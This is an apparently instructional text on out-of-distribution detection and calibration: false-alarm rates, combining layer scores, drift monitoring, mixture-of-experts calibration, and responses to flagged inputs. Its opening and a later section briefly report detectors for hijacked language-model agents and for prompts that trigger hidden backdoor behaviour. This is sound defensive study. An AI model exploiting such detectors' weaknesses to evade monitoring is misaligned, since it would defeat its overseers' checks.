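Real detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for attacks that take control of language-model agents. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be right. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.936, and 23.8% of its alerts were right at the 2% rate, but it caught 68.2% of attacks instead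 of the intended 80%. The results also depended on which harmless runs the test included, because several detectors flagged harmless runs far more often when those runs resembled attacks.

A low false-alarm rate can matter more than a better ranking. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble with a single detector of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alerts are right but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble raises false alarms 9.4 times as often. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers agents trained by trial and error, also finds that a detector's score can separate normal from abnormal situations well but be slow to cross its calibrated threshold. A builder should therefore compare detectors at a false-alarm rate the service can tolerate, using a realistic share of inputs the model has not learned to handle.

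### Many tokens and many layers

These figures assume one test per input. Suppose a builder instead tests 24 layers separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and flags the input if any layer exceeds its threshold. If the layers were independent, 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71% of covered inputs would raise an alarm, or about 7,000 of the 9,900 in the example. Layers that process the same input tend to agree, so the real figure is usually lower, but the builder can't tell how much lower from the individual thresholds. An ordinary 500-token prompt in the Qwen model involves 24,000 routing decisions, and about 1,200 of them would exceed a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

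The simplest solution is to reduce each prompt's scores to one number before calibrating, using the same rule for every prompt, such as the average or the maximum, and then compute a single p-value from the results. This controls false alarms however strongly the tokens and layers depend on each other, because the calibration prompts contain the same dependence. The choice of rule affects only which inputs the detector catches. An average is better for detecting a faint signal spread over the whole prompt, and a maximum is better for detecting a single unknown name.

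Thresholds on a prompt's maximum token score need extra care because the maximum grows with prompt length. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding a cutoff, the chance that at least one token exceeds it is 5% for a 50-token prompt and 63% for a 1,000-token prompt, so a single threshold would mostly flag long prompts. Calibrating separately for short, medium and long prompts largely removes this effect.

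When the scores have very different scales, it can be easier to convert each to a p-value and combine the p-values. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) lists four rules for combining p-values from K layers, each with a constant meant to control false alarms however the p-values depend on one another. The table applies these rules to two made-up inputs, each with p-values from three layers.

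| Combined p-value | Layers: 0.01, 0.20, 0.30 | Layers: 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| K × smallest (Bonferroni) | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| ln K × harmonic mean | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| e × geometric mean | 0.229 | 0.054 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.340 | 0.040 |

At a threshold of 0.05, Bonferroni flags the input that is very unusual at one layer, and the arithmetic mean flags the one that is mildly unusual at every layer. The harmonic mean flags both, but the constant it is multiplied by is too small when there are only a few layers. With two layers, the constant is ln 2. If both layers always give the same p-value, multiplying by ln 2 lowers it by almost a third, so the detector flags 7.2% of covered inputs instead of 5%.

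Gupta and colleagues tested the rules on two medical language models, using the share of neurons they could remove from a layer before the answer changed. Combining three layers gave a higher AUROC than any of their baselines. False alarms stayed within the bound for the model that answers questions about eye diseases, but exceeded it at some high thresholds for the mental health model. The researchers attribute this to unrepresentative calibration data. One baseline, a majority vote between layers, doesn't guarantee that false alarms stay within the bound. If three layers each have a 5% false alarm rate, the vote can flag up to 7.5% of covered inputs when their false alarms overlap in pairs.

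Some rules for combining p-values require them to be independent. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) compares ways to combine layers, including Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. If 24 layers always gave the same p-value, a nominal 5% threshold for Fisher's method would flag 26% of covered inputs. Bates and colleagues found a similar problem when testing a whole batch of inputs at once, because all the p-values share one calibration set. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, its false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20.5%.

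Magesh and colleagues combined up to 11 scores from different layers with a modified Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values and flags the input if the i-th smallest is at most:

α · i / (C · K), with C = (1 + ε) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

The sum in C accounts for any dependence between the scores, and ε adds a margin for the limited size of the calibration set. For 11 scores and α = 10%, the sum is 3.02. Even without the margin, a single score can trigger the alarm only if its p-value is below 0.003, but if all 11 p-values are low, they need only be below 0.033.

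In one comparison, detectors were set to a 10% false-alarm rate and tested on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using four unfamiliar image collections. With one network design, a combination of detectors caught 97.0% to 98.0% of unfamiliar images, the best single method caught 92.3% to 96.0%, and the energy score caught 73.2% to 81.2%. With another design, the combination caught 94.6% to 97.8% and the energy score 42.4% to 96.9%. The combination's main benefit was consistency, which is valuable when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

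Magesh and colleagues also illustrate how a low score can offset a high one when the scores are simply added, as routing entropy did on the foggy road images. If two scores are independent and normal, and an unfamiliar input raises both by one standard deviation, a sum with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 41% of such inputs, while testing each score separately at 2.5% catches 31%. If the input raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, the sum catches only 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, while the separate tests catch 17%.

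### When the traffic changes

A conformal threshold is valid only while covered inputs resemble the calibration set. *SpecGuard* (2026) measured how much a change of task can shift a score. It detects prompts that trigger hidden malicious behaviour by recording how often a large model accepts the tokens that a smaller one proposes. Acceptance was high on structured tasks such as mathematics, and lower and more variable on open-ended summaries. The score still separated normal from malicious prompts on the summaries (AUROC 0.874), but a threshold set on mathematics problems would have flagged too many summarisation prompts. The paper recommends recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic from the deployment, which doesn't require a new detector.

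Recalibrating requires inputs known to be covered, but live traffic is unlabelled. Suppose the number of flags in the example rises from 575 to 800. The scores of covered inputs could have drifted, raising the false-alarm rate to 7.3% with the same 100 uncovered inputs as before, or the false-alarm rate could still be 5% with 400 uncovered inputs. Changing the threshold to flag fewer inputs would be sensible in the first case and harmful in the second. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled scores can't, in general, distinguish drift from contamination by uncovered inputs. Labelling a random sample of 50 flagged inputs would usually show which case applies, because 10% of flags are right in the first case and 40% in the second. Labelling a random sample of unflagged inputs would show whether misses have increased too.

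To notice promptly when flags become more frequent, a builder can keep a running score. The method in *SCOPE* starts the score at 1 and multiplies it by one factor after each flagged input and by another after each accepted one. With a baseline rate of 5% and a suspected rate of 8%, the factors are 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 and 0.92/0.95 = 0.968. As long as the chance of a flag stays at or below 5%, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone checks it. If the rate rises to 8%, the score typically reaches 100 after about 570 inputs. A score of 100 is evidence that the flag rate is above 5%, but it doesn't identify the cause. The score could also eventually reach 100 because an unlucky calibration set produced a threshold whose true false-alarm rate was above 5% from the start.

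### Calibrated experts in a mixture that is not calibrated

A change in traffic can also make a calibrated probability inaccurate, and the way a system routes its inputs affects how easily this happens. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines whether a mixture whose experts are each calibrated on the training inputs they receive stays calibrated as a whole when the mix of inputs changes.

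Under hard routing, calibration survives a broad class of shifts in the inputs. Each input goes to one expert, so the system's confidence is that expert's confidence. Suppose a mathematics expert and a history expert are each right on 70% of the answers they give with 0.7 confidence. The combined system is then right on 70% of such answers whether the inputs are mostly mathematics or mostly history. More generally, if each expert is calibrated, the system stays calibrated under any shift that leaves accuracy unchanged for each pair of chosen expert and reported confidence.

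Soft routing has no such protection. The system's confidence is a weighted average of the experts' predictions, and different combinations can give the same average. Wong and colleagues call each set of routing weights and expert predictions a configuration. One configuration might give equal weight to predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, and another weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to predictions of 0.8 and 0.4. Both give a confidence of 0.7. Suppose answers from the first are right 50% of the time and answers from the second 90% of the time. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, 70% of the answers are right overall, and the system looks perfectly calibrated.

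Now the traffic changes so that 90% of these inputs produce the first configuration and 10% the second. Accuracy falls to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%, while the system still reports 0.7. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs in the example have this confidence, wrong answers among them rise from 300 to 460. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because the two configurations have the same confidence score and so receive the same correction.

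Wong and colleagues prove a general version. Let m(s) be the accuracy of configuration s, let p be the reported confidence, and let a(s) be how much more common s is in the new traffic than in training. Averaging over the training inputs with confidence p:

accuracy − p = average of a(s) · (m(s) − p) / average of a(s)

The result is zero for every possible shift only if each configuration's accuracy equals its reported confidence. Training on average accuracy doesn't ensure this, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

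The contrast with hard routing is less sharp than it sounds. If one expert reports 0.7 confidence on two kinds of question, and is right on 50% of one and 90% of the other, a change in their mix makes a hard-routed system miscalibrated in the same way. The proof for hard routing assumes that such shifts don't occur. The experts in the soft-routed example don't all stay calibrated, although the paper describes them that way. If each expert's routing-weighted errors still averaged zero on the new traffic, the system's average confidence would equal its average accuracy, and in the example it doesn't. The theorem is best read as a warning that calibrating the experts on training data doesn't ensure that the mixture stays calibrated when the inputs change.

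The proposed remedy is to change the training. Since nobody knows which configurations will become more common, the method gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss:

weight of example i = exp(η · lossᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η · lossⱼ)

With η = 2, the value used in the experiments, an example whose loss is 1 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. Robust MoE applies this weighting to every example in a training batch. Robust Filtered keeps the ordinary loss for all examples and adds the weighted loss only for those where the mixture did worse than its best expert or the experts disagreed substantially.

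The experiments used small mixtures of four experts on a shared network. One test set was the 327 CIFAR-10 test images on which human labellers disagreed most. Another contained online comments that mention demographic groups, which classifiers often wrongly flag as toxic. A third contained drawings from the PACS dataset, for a model trained only on photographs, paintings and cartoons. The table gives the ECE, where lower is better.

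| Test inputs | One network, no routing | Soft-routed mixture | Experts calibrated separately | Robust MoE | Robust Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CIFAR-10 test images | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.013 |
| Ambiguous images | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.122 |
| Ambiguous images, after temperature scaling | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.241 | 0.115 | 0.139 |
| Comments about demographic groups | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
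| The same comments, after temperature scaling | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Drawings | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.065 |

Calibrating the experts separately helped only a little on the ambiguous images and the comments, and not at all on the drawings. The new training methods reduced the error by more than half in all three cases. However, accuracy on all CIFAR-10 images fell from 92.0% to 90.4% with Robust MoE and to 91.0% with Robust Filtered. On paintings held out from training, it fell from 76.7% to 69.2% with Robust MoE and to 73.2% with Robust Filtered. On the comments, it rose slightly.

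Temperature scaling made Robust MoE better calibrated on ordinary images, lowering its ECE from 0.090 to 0.036, but worse calibrated on ambiguous ones. The model was probably underconfident on ordinary images, so the single fitted temperature raised its confidence on all images, including the ambiguous ones, where it was already too high.

The results support the training method better than they support the explanation. A single network with no routing was about as badly calibrated on the ambiguous images and the comments as the soft-routed mixture, so routing can't be the main cause of the error there. The researchers did not apply their weighting to the single network, which might have improved just as much, and they did not test a hard-routed model. They expect the problem to persist in large language models, where more experts allow more configurations, but the theorem doesn't apply there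 directly because an MoE layer in these models averages hidden vectors rather than predictions, and many layers follow it.

The mathematical guarantee does not cover inputs unlike any seen in training. It bounds the average loss on new traffic by the weighted training loss plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two distributions. The penalty becomes infinite if the new traffic includes inputs that could never have occurred in training, because no reweighting of the training examples can produce them. Calibration still improved on the drawings, which are close to such a case. This is encouraging for new styles of familiar objects, but every drawing showed one of the seven kinds of object the model had learned. The experiments did not include inputs with no correct answer among the model's options, for which any confidence above zero is too high.

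## Deciding what to do with a flagged input

A flag is useful only if acting on it produces a better result than the original answer. The right action depends on why the score was low. Passing an unreadable photograph to a larger model wastes computation, but a query that reached the wrong module may only need to be sent to a different one.

| Response | What the flag has to mean | When the response is wasted |
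|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | The answer is probably wrong | The answer would have been right |
| Pass to a person | The answer is probably wrong and a person can do better | The input is ambiguous or unreadable for people too |
| Use a general model | The input lies outside the specialized module's field | The general model lacks the same knowledge |
| Consult several modules | Another module can handle the input | No module covers it |
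| Retrieve information | A search can supply a missing fact | The search returns the wrong passage |
| Train a new module | Many similar inputs lie in a coverage gap | The router is at fault, or the inputs have little in common |

Declining to answer a flagged input requires only a score that predicts errors. Consulting other modules also requires one of them to succeed, and low confidence is no evidence that one will. In the pool of nine language models that Lu and colleagues studied, even a perfect choice of second model would have corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

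### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only the inputs with the highest scores and declines the rest. Builders judge it by plotting the error rate among answered inputs against the share of inputs answered. For example, a model that gets 120 of 1,000 labelled inputs wrong has a 12% error rate when it answers all of them. The builder sorts the 1,000 inputs by confidence and recalculates the error rate as the system declines more of the least confident ones.

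| Share answered | Inputs answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 52 | 6.5% |
| 60% | 600 | 22 | 3.7% |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |

With a random score, the error rate would stay near 12% however many inputs the system answered. A perfect score would let the system answer up to 88% of inputs without error. Declining the 200 inputs with the lowest confidence prevents 68 errors but also loses 132 correct answers.

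Unlike AUROC, this curve reflects both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the model. A second model that answered every input and got only 5% wrong would do better than this one does when answering 80% of them, even if the second model's confidence were useless.

The curve applies only to traffic that resembles the test data. If 50 inputs of a new kind arrive with normal scores and the model gets them all wrong, it makes 102 errors on 850 answered inputs instead of 52 on 800. The error rate rises from 6.5% to 12%, although the threshold and the model have not changed.

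### When an input is worth passing on

Choosing a point on the curve requires comparing costs. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Answering has an expected cost of p · E. If reviewers are always right, reviewing costs R, so the system should pass the input on when:

p · E > R, or p > R / E

If an error costs $50 and a review costs $4, the system should send any input with an error probability above 8% to a reviewer. If an error costs $1,000, the cutoff falls to 0.4%. A service that answers questions about film trivia and drug doses therefore needs a different threshold for each.

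Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer gets the input wrong with probability q, the rule becomes:

(p − q) · E > R

With q = 0.03, the cutoff in the first example rises from 8% to 11%. The same formula works for any fallback, with q as the fallback's error probability on that input and R as its extra cost. If the model and the fallback are both almost certain to get an input wrong, p and q are both close to 1, and passing the input on gains nothing, however low its score is.

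Consider again the service with 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are uncovered. Suppose the model gets every uncovered input wrong and every covered one right, reviewers are always right, and the costs are $50 and $4. The table gives approximate savings for the detectors with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.65.

| False-alarm rate | AUROC 0.96: reviews | AUROC 0.96: net saving | AUROC 0.65: reviews | AUROC 0.65: net saving |
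|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 575 | $1,700 | 509 | −$1,300 |
| 1% | 155 | $2,200 | 103 | −$200 |
| 0.1% | 37 | $1,200 | 10 | −$15 |

The weak detector loses money at all three thresholds. The strong one saves the most at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 5% rate, 14% of its flags are correct, which is well above the 8% cutoff. But moving from 1% to 5% adds 420 reviews, and only 24 of them (5.7%) find an uncovered input, which is below the cutoff. A builder should therefore judge a threshold by the inputs close to it rather than by the average over all flags.

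The rule needs an error probability, which neither a raw confidence score nor a conformal p-value provides. The builder can estimate that probability by labelling a random sample of inputs with scores near the proposed threshold and counting the errors.

### Passing an input to a larger model

A cascade runs a small model first and passes the input to a larger one if the small model's confidence is too low. *ORXE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a cascade from 20 pretrained image classifiers, ordered from small to large. The system accepts an answer if the model's highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold. If the confidence is very low, the system can skip the next model, which would probably fail too.

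The researchers chose the thresholds to minimize a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) · computing cost + λ · (1 − accuracy)

A higher λ gives more importance to accuracy. They also added a penalty for relying on small models, which tend to be overconfident.

On ImageNet, the cascade reached 88.35% accuracy with an average of 45.3 billion operations per image. The best single model in the cascade reached 88.34% with 61.6 billion, so the cascade matched it with 26% less computation. Another setting reached 87.34% with 10.3 billion operations. The researchers selected the models using the same test images, which could have inflated these results, but the cascade also did well on a separate collection of similar photographs.

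Running a larger model only when a smaller one has low confidence saves computation. This works if low confidence identifies images on which the larger model does better, even if it doesn't identify unfamiliar ones. The system never declines to answer, because the last model answers every image that reaches it. On 50,000 sketches, accuracy fell noticeably and the confidence scores became less reliable. All 20 models had been trained on photographs, so a larger one was not necessarily a good fallback. A builder who expects such inputs could add a confidence threshold after the last model and send images that score below it to a person.

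### Retrieving more information

Many language models answer from passages that a search engine retrieves. This takes much less computation than reading whole documents, but it fails if the search returns the wrong passages. *Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina et al., 2026) uses token entropy to decide when the passages are not enough. A classifier first sends questions about a whole document directly to a model that can read very long inputs. For other questions, the system answers from the passages and averages the entropy of the first 30 tokens of its answer. If the average exceeds 1.2, it discards the answer and gives the full documents to the long-input model.

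On the LongBench v2 test, plain retrieval scored 41.2%, the combined system 56.9%, and the long-input model 58.4%. The combined system cost about 2.4 cents per query across the experiments, compared with 8.2 cents for using the long-input model every time.

In a separate test with 2,000 answers about financial filings, 94% of answers with an entropy below 0.6 were factually grounded, and the other 6% were ungrounded despite their low entropy. If a service accepted 10,000 such low-entropy answers without review, about 600 would be ungrounded. At $50 per error, they would cost $30,000. Reviewing all 10,000 at $4 each would cost $40,000, so accepting them would still be the better choice under the cost rule. At $100 per error, the errors would cost $60,000, so reviewing would be better.

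The 94% figure also covers only answers with an entropy below 0.6. The system accepts answers up to its threshold of 1.2, and those between 0.6 and 1.2 are probably wrong more often. Of the answers with an entropy above 1.8, 72% contained hallucinations. The test included misleading passages designed to raise entropy, which may have made errors easier to detect than they would be in ordinary use.

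The benchmark results suggest a much higher error rate among accepted answers. The combined system got 43.1% of LongBench v2 wrong. Its average cost was 29% of the long-input model's, so if the queries sent to that model had typical costs, they made up at most about 29% of the total. Even if the long-input model got all of those wrong, about a fifth of the answers accepted from retrieval would also have been wrong. A lower threshold could not have helped much, because the long-input model would still have gotten 41.6% wrong if it had handled every query.

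It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the entropy threshold. Olufadewa and colleagues report that the system escalated 18.2% of queries. For these queries alone to raise the LongBench v2 score by 15.7 points, the long-input model would have to score 86 points higher on them than retrieval did, which is implausible for a model that averages 58.4%. The 18.2% may exclude queries that the classifier sent directly to the long-input model, or the system's retrieval may have been better than the plain version.

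The researchers also examined 100 failures with high entropy. In 67 of them, the top passage was related to the question but contradicted the facts, so reading the full documents was a sensible response. The other 33 may have needed a different response. But in a lookup task with 500,000 tokens of text, the long-input model's accuracy fell by 14 points when the relevant item was in the middle. Retrieval handled most of these queries without the long-input model.

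### Consulting other specialists

A builder can add a second model to handle inputs that the main model has not learned. *Adaptive Confidence Smoothing for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (Atzmon and Chechik, 2018) combines an ordinary classifier for known classes with a model that recognizes new classes from descriptions, such as a list of a bird's features. A gate uses both models' confidence scores to estimate the probability that an image shows a known class. The gate can't train on the real new classes, so the researchers set aside some known classes to stand in for them.

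An earlier design sent each image to only one of the two specialists. Atzmon and Chechik run both and blend their predictions:

p(class) = p(class | known) · p(known) + p(class | new) · p(new)

The gate is too unreliable for hard routing. On animal photographs, it had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.867 for the highest softmax probability. Yet when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known animals, it also accepted 45.5% of new ones. The corresponding figures were 77.5% for new scene classes and 72.0% for new bird species. A hard router with this threshold would send every accepted image from a new class to a specialist that has no correct label for it.

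Blending creates a different problem, because a specialist can be confidently wrong about images outside its field. Suppose the gate gives an 80% probability that an image shows one of 40 known classes and 20% that it shows one of 10 new ones. The known-class specialist gives its top class a probability of 0.2, and the new-class specialist gives its top class 0.9. Weighted by the gate's probabilities, these scores become 0.16 and 0.18, so the blend picks the new class even though the gate gave the known classes a higher probability.

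The researchers correct this by mixing each specialist's probabilities with equal probabilities for all its classes. The lower the probability the gate gives a specialist, the more equal that specialist's class probabilities become. The new class's 0.9 becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the known class's 0.2 becomes 0.165. After weighting, the known class scores higher, with 0.132 against 0.052 for the new class.

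With both changes, accuracy on new animals was 52.8%, compared with 21.8% when the description-based model alone handled both known and new classes. Accuracy on known animals also rose, from 73.6% to 80.0%. This response works only if someone has described the new classes in advance, because an animal with no description would still get one of the available labels.

If a system has only a few modules, it can run them all and check whether the input belongs to any of them. Chen, Chua and Maul (2020), in *Towards a Universal Gating Network for Mixtures of Experts*, trained a small network for each expert module to predict from the expert's internal activity whether an input belongs to it. With one expert for the digits 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9, this method reached 97.3% overall accuracy, compared with 92.9% for choosing the expert with the largest output.

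If neither network recognizes the input, the system goes back to choosing the largest output. This discards what could be its best sign that it has not learned to handle the input. A builder could instead have the system decline the input or pass it to a person, after checking how often both networks reject inputs that are foreign to the system. The experiment did not measure this, because every test image belonged to one of the experts.

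### Adding a module when none fits

In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another. Some systems add a module whenever the existing ones fit a new task poorly. A false alarm wastes memory and training on an unneeded module, while a miss leaves the new task to modules that don't suit it.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning*, pair each adapter with a small autoencoder, much as Expert Gate does. They turn each autoencoder's reconstruction error r into a standardized score:

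z = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on the autoencoder's training data. The system adds an adapter to a layer if z exceeds a threshold for every autoencoder in that layer. All the scores can be high at once, so this trigger keeps the information that Expert Gate's softmax discards.

In one test with five image tasks, the system added adapters for the first three and reused them for the last two. When it was prevented from adding adapters after the first task, final accuracy fell from 89.6% to 83.7% on one benchmark and from 53.3% to 49.9% on another. With low thresholds, the system added more adapters for a small gain in accuracy. With thresholds above about 1.5, it rarely added any and risked adapting too little.

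*CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trigger for robots, averaging z over all the data for a new task. Raising the threshold from 0 to 20 cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16. The robot learned new tasks slightly less well but forgot almost nothing.

The system adds an adapter to every expandable layer for the first task, and at least one for each later task even if the trigger never fires. With ten tasks and six layers, the minimum is 15 adapters. At a threshold of 20, the trigger therefore had almost no effect. The result mainly shows that one adapter per later task was nearly enough, not that the trigger chose the right tasks.

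A trigger can also fire every time. In *Learning without Overwriting*, Bakshi, Pattanaik and Srinivasan (2026) train a separate specialist for each new image task and measure how much of its features' length lies outside the space that the old features span. If this score exceeds 0.2, their system adds 64 channels to the shared network. Every task scored between about 0.57 and 0.73, so the system added channels each time. It keeps a specialist of 2.8 million parameters for each new task whether or not it adds channels, so a better trigger would save only the channels.

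The high scores may not mean that the tasks were new. When the second task arrived, the features had 64 channels and the old features spanned 32 dimensions. A random direction would have about half its squared length outside that space, which gives a score of about 0.71, close to the measured 0.702. The new specialist started from random weights and learned separately, so nothing would make its channels line up with the old ones, even on a familiar task. Training a second specialist on an old task and computing its score would test this explanation.

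*LACE* (Tathe, 2026) uses the training loss as the trigger. When the loss exceeds 2.5 times its average over the last 50 steps, the network gains one dimension in its middle layer. With ten kinds of synthetic text, it grew nine times, once for each change of text, with no reported false alarms. But a small network that never grew reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the growing one, so the trigger had detected changes in the data rather than a lack of capacity.

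With 50 kinds of text and a much smaller starting network, capacity did matter, and the network grew too little. It added 30 dimensions over 49 changes and reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for a network that never grew and 88.4% for one that was large from the start. By these figures, growth closed 54% of the gap between those two, although Tathe reports 73%.

A trigger's timing is better tested against a system that adds the same number of modules at random times than against one that never grows. Almost any added capacity may help, so outperforming a system that never grows doesn't show that the trigger's timing is good.

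### Diagnosing a group of flagged inputs

A builder can rarely tell from one flagged input why its score was low, but can often tell from a group of similar inputs. Suppose a detector has flagged 300 questions on related subjects, and people have supplied the correct answers. The builder can then look for the cause in stages.

1. Run every module on each question several times, and score the best one only on attempts that were not used to choose it.
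2. Sort the results. Suppose the module that the router chose meets the required standard on 90 questions, only a different module does on 60, and no module does on 150. The first 90 are false alarms and the next 60 are routing errors. Neither group needs a new module.
3. Check the other 150 for corruption and ambiguity. Look for cut-off text or missing attachments, and have two people answer each question independently. Suppose 30 questions are damaged and 20 get conflicting answers because they are unclear. The system should ask the user to resend or clarify these.
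4. Divide the remaining 100 into 60 for training a trial module and 40 for testing it. Keep all questions from the same user or document on the same side of the split.
5. Train a copy of the closest existing module on the same 60 questions and test it on the same 40.

Suppose the trial module answers 28 of the 40 test questions correctly and the retrained copy answers 10. Each result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the difference is too large to be luck. If the copy had done as well as the trial module and still handled its old inputs, extending the existing module might have been enough.

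If a trial module learns its training questions but fails the test, it may need more examples, or the shared layers may have removed a distinction the task requires. A probe on earlier layers can help tell these cases apart.

The 60 training questions all come from inputs with suspicious scores. Similar questions with normal scores may differ from them, so the builder should add some of those from random audits. The builder should then test the complete system separately, because the router may not send the right questions to the new module, or may send it questions that another module used to answer correctly.

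A module that succeeds in a trial may still not be ready to work alone. If it is wrong on 30% of questions and each error costs $50, its mistakes cost an average of $15 per question, while a review costs $4. It could draft answers for reviewers at first, and answer alone only on the kinds of questions where its error rate in tests is below 8%, since its mistakes would then cost less than a review.
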